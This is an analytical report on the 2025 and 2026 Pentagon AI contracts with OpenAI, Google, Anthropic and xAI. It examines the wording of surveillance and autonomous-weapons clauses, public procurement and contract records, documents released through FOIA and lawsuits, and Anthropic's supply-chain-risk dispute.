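Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and he told the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the strategy. Many Pentagon safeguards, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are department policy rather than statute. If a contract forbids only what that policy forbids, the Pentagon can loosen the contract's limits by changing the policy, unless the contract specifies the version in force on a certain date.

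The memo doesn't contain the clause, and its wording varies by company. OpenAI's classified contract permits "all lawful purposes", and Google's reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon had already asked OpenAI to allow "all lawful uses" when arranging to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept those terms.

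### OpenAI's February text

OpenAI signed its classified agreement hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The two paragraphs OpenAI published the next day first permit use for all lawful purposes and then list restrictions.

The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than human control. If no other rule requires human control, the restriction forbids nothing. The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing before the Pentagon uses AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which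 suggests that the contract doesn't ban such uses.

OpenAI's red line, by contrast, rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. To make up the difference, the company relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is probably right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could take orders from a distant server.

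The paragraph on intelligence is similar. When the Pentagon handles private information, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other existing rules. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. It also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits. The February restrictions mostly repeat duties the Pentagon already had. They still have some value, because an illegal use would also breach the contract and give OpenAI grounds to leave.

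OpenAI says the contract also refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes in law or policy wouldn't loosen it. This would be a valuable protection, but the published clauses don't include that wording. They give a date only for the weapons directive. They name the "FISA Act of 1978", but Congress has amended that law many times, so the name doesn't settle which version applies. "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force at the time. The wording may well be in the unpublished part of the contract. It could matter soon, because the law firm Crowell & Moring, in a note to clients titled *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expected the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

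### The March amendment

After the February text drew heavy criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Pentagon to rework the deal. On March 2 the company published two more clauses. The first says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this ban to cover deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought.

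The amendment improves on the February text, which mentioned only "private information". Axios pointed out that this wording would have left out the location, browsing and financial data that brokers sell. The new ban also no longer includes the word "unconstrained". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, publicly backed the revised terms and said the original wording had left too many questions open, according to The Decoder.

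The remaining weaknesses are in a few words, including "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman says this phrase could either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the rest of the published text supports the second reading, because it defines OpenAI's limits in terms of laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. The Intercept noted that officials also said the surveillance programs Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 were legal.

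"Intentionally" is a familiar word in surveillance law. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, forbade the government to "intentionally target" people in the United States. The NSA still gathered many Americans' messages by targeting the foreigners they were writing to. It called this collection "incidental" because Americans weren't the targets, though officials knew it would happen. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed a few months later that it routinely did.

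An analyst might ask OpenAI's model to map a foreign group's contacts and get back profiles of several hundred Americans. Tillipman worries that the Pentagon could call this an incidental result of a broader task. She suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or requiring special handling for them.

None of the published clauses defines "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that tracking and monitoring mean watching someone over time, so a single request for everyone who attended a protest and then booked a flight would be neither. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, but the definitions are missing whatever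 his motives. The term "U.S. persons" is also narrower than it looks, because in FISA it covers citizens and permanent residents but not people living in the country on work or student visas.

A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may have accepted the clauses so quickly because it did not want to spy on Americans, or because it thought the wording would barely restrict it. Its agreement fits both explanations about equally well.

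### Google's reported terms

Google extended an existing Pentagon agreement to classified work in late April 2026. The Information, a technology news outlet, described the terms, citing a person familiar with the matter. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main restriction, in which the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (expressly including target selection) "without appropriate human oversight and control".

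Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal force. He thinks it signals that such uses would be unwelcome, but that the Pentagon wouldn't breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to step in between identifying a target and ordering fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported both views. The oversight phrase may also apply to surveillance, since it comes at the end of the list. On that reading, the parties disapprove of mass surveillance only when it lacks appropriate human oversight.

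Two other reported terms weaken Google's position further. The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The filter term may serve a legitimate purpose, since a bomb disposal unit may need answers about explosives that a consumer chatbot would refuse to give. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own filters, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that Google's contract is reportedly the more permissive of the two.

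In one respect Google's text is broader, because it names target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses never mention.

A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson listed areas where Google helps government agencies, such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance, but listing typical uses doesn't limit other uses.

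Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses a model, but it can still decline particular jobs, such as building a weapon around it. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

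### The bans Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law allowed a use. Tillipman writes that it reportedly sought explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and wanted to keep the power to enforce them. Under such a contract, a mass domestic surveillance program would be a breach even if Pentagon lawyers correctly concluded that it was legal. Under OpenAI's February text, that conclusion would almost be enough to permit the program.

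Anthropic's proposed bans may also have loopholes, but outsiders can't check because nobody has published the wording. A ban on "mass" surveillance doesn't cover surveillance of a few people, and a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons doesn't cover weapons in which a person has some part. OpenAI's amended clause omits "mass", so on paper it could protect a single American whom Anthropic's ban would not. The Washington Post reported that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. This doesn't violate Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons if people decide whether to strike.

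### After a breach

If OpenAI thinks the Pentagon has used its models in a way the contract forbids, the government still decides first what the contract means. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek compensation later. Resolving the dispute might take months or years, by which time the surveillance or strike in question would be long over.

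Other Transaction agreements are outside the law that governs those disputes, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI didn't say what type of contract it signed in February. The files released by the government include the February 27 document as an amendment, presumably to OpenAI's 2025 Other Transaction award. OpenAI says it could terminate "as with any contract" if the Pentagon violated the terms, but it hasn't published a termination clause.

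Termination may also be hard to carry out. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A national security memorandum on AI that Trump signed in June directs agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system that warfighters depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's note.

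The June memorandum could conflict with OpenAI's control of its safety stack, which the company says also lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. A filter can block a forbidden request before any harm occurs, which a lawsuit can't do. But if OpenAI updates a filter and the model refuses requests it used to answer, the Pentagon might call that degrading the system. Tillipman had already asked which term would take precedence if the filters blocked a lawful use, and the published text contains no answer. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

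### A checklist for contract wording

The table applies six questions to the three sets of terms.

| Question | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, as reported in April 2026 | What Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ban a duty or an intention? | A duty, but it covers only intentional surveillance, and weapons only where existing rules require human control | An intention | A duty |
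| Are its terms defined? | Not in the published text | Not in the reported text | Unknown |
| Who interprets them? | The government first | The government, and Google has no veto | Anthropic wanted power to enforce its own limits |
| Can the rule change later? | OpenAI says today's standards stay binding, but hasn't published that clause | The reported text fixes no standard of oversight, and the government can ask for looser filters | Probably only with Anthropic's consent |
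| What is the remedy? | OpenAI says it can terminate | None reported | Unknown |
| Can the company see a breach? | OpenAI says it can, through its safety stack | Probably very little on isolated networks | Doubtful, since Anthropic's chief executive didn't know whether the military had used Claude in a deadly airstrike |

Good answers to the other questions protect people much less if a company can't see how the military uses its model. Anthropic's bans look like the most strongly worded, but the company would have struggled to enforce them on a system that another firm ran.

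Missing definitions do more damage in AI contracts than in most. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, examines a data clause that the government's main civilian purchasing agency is drafting. The clause does not define "government usage context", but a supplier's systems would apply the phrase continuously, long before any court interpreted it. Nothing requires the supplier to record its decisions, so the agency might never learn of one it would dispute. By contrast, the Pentagon decides first whether a task on a classified network is surveillance, and the developer may not learn of that decision. Tillipman proposes three questions to define the civilian phrase, including whether the data reveal how the government works.

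### How reliable the texts are

OpenAI chose which passages to publish and had reason to pick the most reassuring ones, so a weakness in them is stronger evidence about the contract than a strength. When critics attacked the February text, OpenAI negotiated new language instead of pointing to a better clause elsewhere in the contract. This suggests that it didn't have one, though it may have wanted clearer wording, as it said. Axios reported that the parties hadn't formally signed the amendment when its text came out. Definitions or limits on remedies in the rest of the contract could weaken the published passages. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

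Google's clauses became public through a single news report. Google confirmed the deal, and its spokesperson's statement closely resembled the reported restriction, so that part is probably accurate. A source also confirmed the "all lawful use" permission to Axios. The term on safety filters has less support. A leaker may pick a contract's most embarrassing passages, while a company publishes its most flattering ones, so comparing Google's leaked clauses with OpenAI's published ones may exaggerate the difference between the two contracts.

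Both may also be out of date, since the Pentagon didn't publish the terms of the agreements it announced with the two companies on May 1.

### Whether the NSA is still excluded

On March 2 OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Neither of the new clauses contains this promise. Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the Iran war. OpenAI wrote in its post that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which outsiders would find harder to notice. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

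The exclusion was narrow even in March. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that OpenAI then had an active $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. One officer has led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, but Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the statement.

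OpenAI still had the same text on its website on July 26. In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said "We want access to all the models" but named no companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a model for intelligence work or only testing it. An executive order in June required the NSA to test how well AI models can hack, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of these assessments. The NSA could therefore test OpenAI's models without using its services in the sense OpenAI probably meant. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

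No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the exclusion probably still held in the narrow form OpenAI described. This conclusion is weak because such an agreement could well be classified, and OpenAI's statement doesn't commit the company to announcing one.

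## What public contract records show and leave out

OpenAI's training contract with Cyber Command was never secret, though it went unnoticed. The US government publishes basic facts about most of its unclassified contracts, including the winner, the buying office, the dates and the amount. These records almost never include the terms, so outsiders generally can't use them to check whether a contract bans surveillance. But the records may show, without a leak, that the Pentagon is paying a company that says it does no military work.

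### Tracing a contract

The search starts with the company's legal name and the names of its subsidiaries and resellers, which can be hard to trace. When SAIC, the contractor on Topsail, split in 2013, the spun-off company took the name SAIC and the original company became Leidos. Poulson needed more than 60 company identification numbers to match records to firms in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), a study for the nonprofit Tech Inquiry.

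Outsiders can next search SAM.gov, a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian purchasing agency. On February 24, 2026, its award search replaced the one in the Federal Procurement Data System, which most older guides and studies mention. According to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, anyone with an account can search by keyword, agency or company name. The results cover unclassified contract actions above a small-purchase limit and any later changes to them, regardless of size.

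The contract number in each record shows the buying office, the fiscal year and the type of agreement. In HQ0034-20-D-0001, HQ0034 is the buying office, 20 is the fiscal year, and D marks an umbrella contract, under which the government places separate orders. A 9 in place of the D marks an Other Transaction agreement.

The dollar amounts in contract records can be misleading. In October 2019, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract called JEDI. In its record, the "obligated" amount, which the government had legally committed, was zero. The "potential" amount, if the government used every option, was $10 billion. Reporters usually quote the potential amount, but the Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021, long before it could have spent anything close to that.

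USAspending.gov, the official site for federal spending, copies procurement data daily and adds payments and the subcontractors the main contractor has reported. The Pentagon also posts a daily list of new contracts, generally those worth at least $7.5 million, with a short description of each. OpenAI's prototype agreement appeared on that list in June 2025, a month before the CDAO announced the awards to the company's three rivals.

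### What drops out

The largest omission is secret work. SAM.gov leaves out all classified awards, and Toh and Ayoub note that Pentagon organizations with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The military's inventories of its AI projects are also secret. Outsiders can therefore learn little from an empty search result about a company that works on classified networks.

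The Pentagon's contract data also appear only after a 90-day delay, so a contract signed on February 27 would show up at the end of May, long after the public argument about it had peaked.

Other Transaction agreements are easy to miss because many never reach USAspending. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, told a Senate committee that GAO had found $77.5 billion of them from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that the Pentagon had reported in SAM.gov but not in USAspending. The law on spending data doesn't mention these agreements. The Treasury thinks agencies shouldn't report them in USAspending, but the White House budget office has told agencies to report them there according to the type of funding they most resemble. GAO's *USAspending.gov Data Completeness* adds that the site has no label for them, so users can't filter for the ones it does include. SAM.gov is the better place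 to start tracing an AI developer, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all received their 2025 Pentagon awards in this form.

The company named on an agreement may not be the one doing the work. About half of the Pentagon's prototype money under these agreements goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that share one manager. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the manager often appears as the vendor. One manager, Advanced Technology International, is listed with $15.5 billion over four years, most of which it passed on to members. GAO found that in July 2022 the Pentagon told its contracting offices to also report the members doing the work, but not to report which consortium they belonged to.

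Subcontract reports are worse. GAO estimated that about 70% of the larger awards in two small-business research programs had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it checked had any subcontract information on USAspending. It also found a grant record listing a $1 quintillion subaward. Readers would recognize that figure as an error, but they could easily overlook a missing record.

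Reporting rules generally require a main contractor to report only the firms it hires directly, so public records leave out the firms those subcontractors hire. The contractor also doesn't have to report general supply deals that serve many of its contracts at once. An integrator that licenses a language model for all its customers could fit that exception well. Its contract would then be public, but the records wouldn't name the model's developer.

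The records that do exist contain mistakes. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) reports that 24 large agencies graded their own procurement data and found an average accuracy of 97.68% across 25 key entries. If the errors fell at random, only about 56% of records would have all 25 entries right. The real share may be higher because errors probably cluster in the same records, or lower because the agencies graded their own work. GAO also found that only 36 of 70 agencies could confirm that they had completed the yearly quality report, though the other 34 accounted for only about a quarter of 1% of the money.

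### What researchers have found in the American records

The military buys much more from technology companies than direct contracts show. Poulson searched the descriptions of federal awards from 2016 to mid-2020 for product names such as "azure" and "govcloud", then removed false matches by hand. The search found 6,860 awards for Microsoft products, 477 for Amazon's and 384 for Google's. Most of these awards went to resellers, and some were from civilian agencies. Amazon's cloud sales to the defense, justice and homeland security departments went almost entirely through firms such as Four Points Technology and ECS Federal. ECS Federal was also the main contractor for Google's work on Maven.

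Of the well-known technology companies in the study, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be avoiding major military and police contracts. Google had published its AI principles two years earlier and was still selling the Pentagon cloud and security services, which those principles allowed. The study is good evidence against the popular idea that Google had left defense work, but it isn't evidence that Google broke its promise on weapons.

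The method depends on the descriptions that contracting officers enter. It would miss a reseller's award described only as "software licenses," so the counts are low estimates. It can also include irrelevant records, and a small share of the 6,860 merely mentioned Microsoft. Poulson kept those on the list but counted their value as zero.

A year later, *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021) added subcontract reports and mapped the suppliers under ECS Federal's three Maven contracts (Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche). They included Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Clarifai, which contributed facial recognition. Subcontract reports can therefore reveal an integrator's suppliers if the integrator files them. In this case they did so four years after Maven began, when Google had already joined and left the project.

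Contract records are less reliable for totals than for the names of contractors. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from Brown University's Watson Institute, cites Tech Inquiry's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet won about $28 billion in military and intelligence awards from 2018 to 2022. The paper also finds that the five largest contracts with big technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. The second figure is mostly money that the government may never spend, so it does not correct the first.

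Toh and Ayoub's study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, is more useful for following one company over time. It lists individual contracts with their numbers, so readers can look them up. In fiscal year 2025, Palantir took in $903 million from defense work and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, took in $912 million, compared with Lockheed Martin's $76 billion. Palantir and Anduril were still growing faster than most large contractors, and Palantir had been a modest defense supplier when Poulson ranked it in 2020.

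Three of the listed contracts cover Palantir's Maven Smart System. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Contract number | Start | What it pays for | Committed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W911QX24D0012 | June 2024 | Developing the system for targeting and logistics | 293 | 1,275 |
| W911QX24D0026 | September 2024 | Access for all the military services | 71 | 100 |
| W519TC25D0039 | July 2025 | Palantir's commercial software, including Maven licenses | 71 | 10,000 |

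The last contract is partly a setback for outsiders, because the Army used it to combine 75 separate Palantir contracts. Future purchases will appear as orders under that one contract, and unless each order has a clear description, it will be hard to tell a payroll tool from a targeting tool.

Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a 2026 report with the Dutch peace organization PAX, finds that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". Contract records can support only part of that claim, by showing that a company sold something to an army. Showing that the company abandoned a red line also requires the old policy, its dates and some evidence of how the army used the product. Google's and OpenAI's deleted bans are better evidence for the claim than any contract award notice.

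### Chinese procurement notices

China's military also publishes some of its purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were state-owned defense companies and research institutes, but many were private firms with no declared state ownership. Like the American records, the notices leave out classified purchases, and the winner's name may not reveal whose model is in the product.

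In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, more than 150 times, and that the company had willingly supported the military. Reuters couldn't verify the count. Even if it is right, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a tender that names the company may only mean that the buyer wants a contractor to run a copy, which doesn't require the company's help or knowledge. The mentions are better evidence of the military's interest in the models than of the company's conduct.

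DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that barred military use. A month later it released R1 under a standard open-source license with no such ban. The change resembles OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare" from its usage policy, although DeepSeek, like Meta with Llama, had little means of enforcing either license.

The cases against Alibaba and Zhipu rest mainly on statements by the US government. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying its research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper couldn't verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. American officials may have good intelligence,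 but they are also engaged in a trade rivalry with China, and a Chinese company would probably deny military work whether or not it did any. An outsider who wouldn't accept the Pentagon's unsupported claims about Anthropic shouldn't accept its unsupported claims about Alibaba either.

### OpenAI's models through Microsoft

In March 2026 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms. The spokesperson didn't say exactly when the Pentagon got access, but said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

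If the report is accurate, the Pentagon may not have broken any rule that applied to it. Its agreement was with Microsoft, which has sold to the military for decades. OpenAI's policy restricted OpenAI's customers, and readers reasonably took it to mean that the military wasn't using OpenAI's models. That impression didn't account for the license OpenAI had given Microsoft, its largest investor. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI knew of these tests, but it knew that Microsoft was reselling its models, and Microsoft announced the government version in June 2023.

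That announcement was the best public clue, and it appeared seven months before OpenAI changed its policy. Contract records would have been less useful. The Pentagon had signed cloud contracts with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle in 2022, and it could have tried a new Microsoft service under an existing order without signing anything new. If an official had bought the service separately and typed "Azure OpenAI" in the description, the record would have become public about 90 days later, between late 2023 and early 2024. A search for "OpenAI" as a vendor would have found nothing, because the vendor would have been Microsoft or one of its resellers.

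The word "workaround" in Gizmodo's headline suggests that someone was trying to evade the ban, but the reporting doesn't establish that. The Pentagon's testers may simply have used a new option in a cloud service they already had.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

Claude reached the military by at least two routes. In July 2025 Anthropic got its own prototype agreement, and it also supplied Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Tillipman treats Claude's place in Palantir's Maven Smart System as separate from the July agreement, so that agreement's terms may not govern Maven, though a researcher who found it might assume they did. Tillipman explains that when a model runs through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may set the rules, with different rights and remedies. Nobody has published that agreement for Claude.

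Toh and Ayoub write that the military used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and then to analyze intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began in February. These accounts, like the Washington Post's report on targets proposed inside Maven, come from the press, not from published military documents, and they don't show how much weight officers gave Claude's proposals. An officer might have checked each one against other sources or approved a long list in minutes.

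Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That claim covers only what the company agreed to. The company seems to have known little about how its tools were actually used, since Amodei couldn't tell Bloomberg whether they had played a part in the airstrike on the schoolchildren. It is plausible that he didn't know, because Palantir ran the software and the Pentagon ran the classified network.

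Outsiders could have learned part of this from public records more than a year in advance. The June 2024 contract in the table shows that Palantir was building a targeting system. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform. From these two facts, outsiders could have guessed by the end of that year that Claude might eventually help choose targets, though not that it was already doing so. The contract names only Palantir. A subcontract report might have named Anthropic, but if Palantir licensed Claude for many customers at once, it probably didn't have to file one.

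By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved its Maven work off Claude, but a model inside an integrator's product can be replaced without any change in who holds the main contract. An outsider watching only award records could have missed both the start and the end of Claude's use in Maven.

### Job advertisements, accreditations and lobbying reports

Job advertisements appear earlier than contracts but are easier to misread. An advertisement for an engineer with a top-secret clearance suggests that a company has classified work or expects some. But the company may only want someone who can receive government warnings about foreign hackers, or it may be bidding for a contract that it then loses. Required experience with targeting systems is much stronger evidence of military work than a required clearance alone, because few civilian jobs need that experience.

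A security accreditation is the government's approval to run a product on a certain kind of network. Some approvals are public, such as those listed by FedRAMP, the government's program for checking cloud services. On the Pentagon's scale, an approval at Impact Level 6 strongly suggests that a company wants secret-level customers, since the process is slow and expensive. It doesn't show whether anyone has used the product, or for what. A missing approval doesn't rule out testing by the military. In 2023, the Pentagon was reportedly testing the Azure OpenAI service, perhaps only with unclassified data, although the service had no top-secret approval.

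Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must file quarterly reports on what they spent, which issues they raised and which offices they contacted. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, roughly double its 2020 figure, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million. The growth at Palantir and Anduril is consistent with seeking defense money, but it's weak evidence that a company's work departs from its commitments, because the reports don't include what the lobbyists asked for. If Anthropic reported contacting the Pentagon in 2026, it could have been seeking a new contract or trying to get the supply chain label removed, and the report would look about the same.

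## Documents released through lawsuits

Contract databases almost never include the terms of a deal, but lawsuits sometimes reveal them. Two did in 2026, one by The Intercept to obtain the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and one by Anthropic over the supply chain label. In the Anthropic case, both sides filed emails and sworn statements describing what the military could do with Claude.

### The July 2025 agreements

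If an agency refuses or ignores a Freedom of Information Act request, the requester can sue. The Intercept did this with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

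The announcements in July 2025 gave few details. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would develop agentic AI, which can carry out complex tasks, for national security missions that the Pentagon didn't specify. Doug Matty, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said openly that the tools would serve "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems. Google spoke of adoption "across enterprise systems", which sounds like office software.

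The contract papers describe a much closer partnership than the announcements did. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies, in turn, comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what is likely to come next. Google also agreed to tell the Pentagon how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulations played as games.

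The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and said such forecasts had so far offered little evidence.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 goes further. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East. This could mean that OpenAI staff help plan strikes. But OpenAI had said publicly that its security-cleared staff would be involved, and an engineer at a headquarters is better placed to notice misuse than one in California. The clause therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI is policing its red lines.

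Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the companies' red lines, because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The passage that The Intercept quotes states only a hope that the partnership will help refine models for work "in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". "Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, driverless supply trucks or software agents. The passage is fair evidence that the companies expected to work close to their red lines, but weak evidence that they crossed them.

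The redactions hide the parts that would matter most. The Pentagon added items to its purchase list as the project grew, and the government blacked out their descriptions. OpenAI's February amendment has a section on system oversight, but it is entirely redacted. The papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but this doesn't show that those companies accepted less oversight, because the only classified-network contract in the release was OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the other classified-network contracts, which may well have such a section.

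### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents is an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 on a separate page, which it and the government both signed on February 6. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

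The Intercept then asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, and a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would share the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI said it had never agreed to the clause and that the Pentagon had removed it from a draft after the company objected.

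The signed page proves that OpenAI agreed to something called P00003, but not that it agreed to this text. Officials may have sent The Intercept the right signature page with the wrong draft, in which case two genuine documents are misleading when read together. It's also possible that OpenAI did sign the clause on February 6 and that the February 27 amendment removed it. That would be consistent with the Pentagon's public statement, in which its spokesperson said only that the phrase isn't in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The amendment has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted the section's entire text.

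OpenAI's account is probably right. Its denial covers past contracts as well as current ones, and a false denial would be reckless because the Pentagon has promised to release the correct version. But that version hadn't appeared when The Intercept published its story, and both denials came from the parties with the most to lose. The Intercept also has an interest, as it disclosed, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

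Even if the document is only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted. Anyone who could compare it with the signed contract would also learn what OpenAI had refused, which would be better evidence of the company's firmness than a blog post. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, so if this is one, it was released by accident.

### Anthropic's refusal and the two rulings

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute. In fall 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

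On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to comply. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label.

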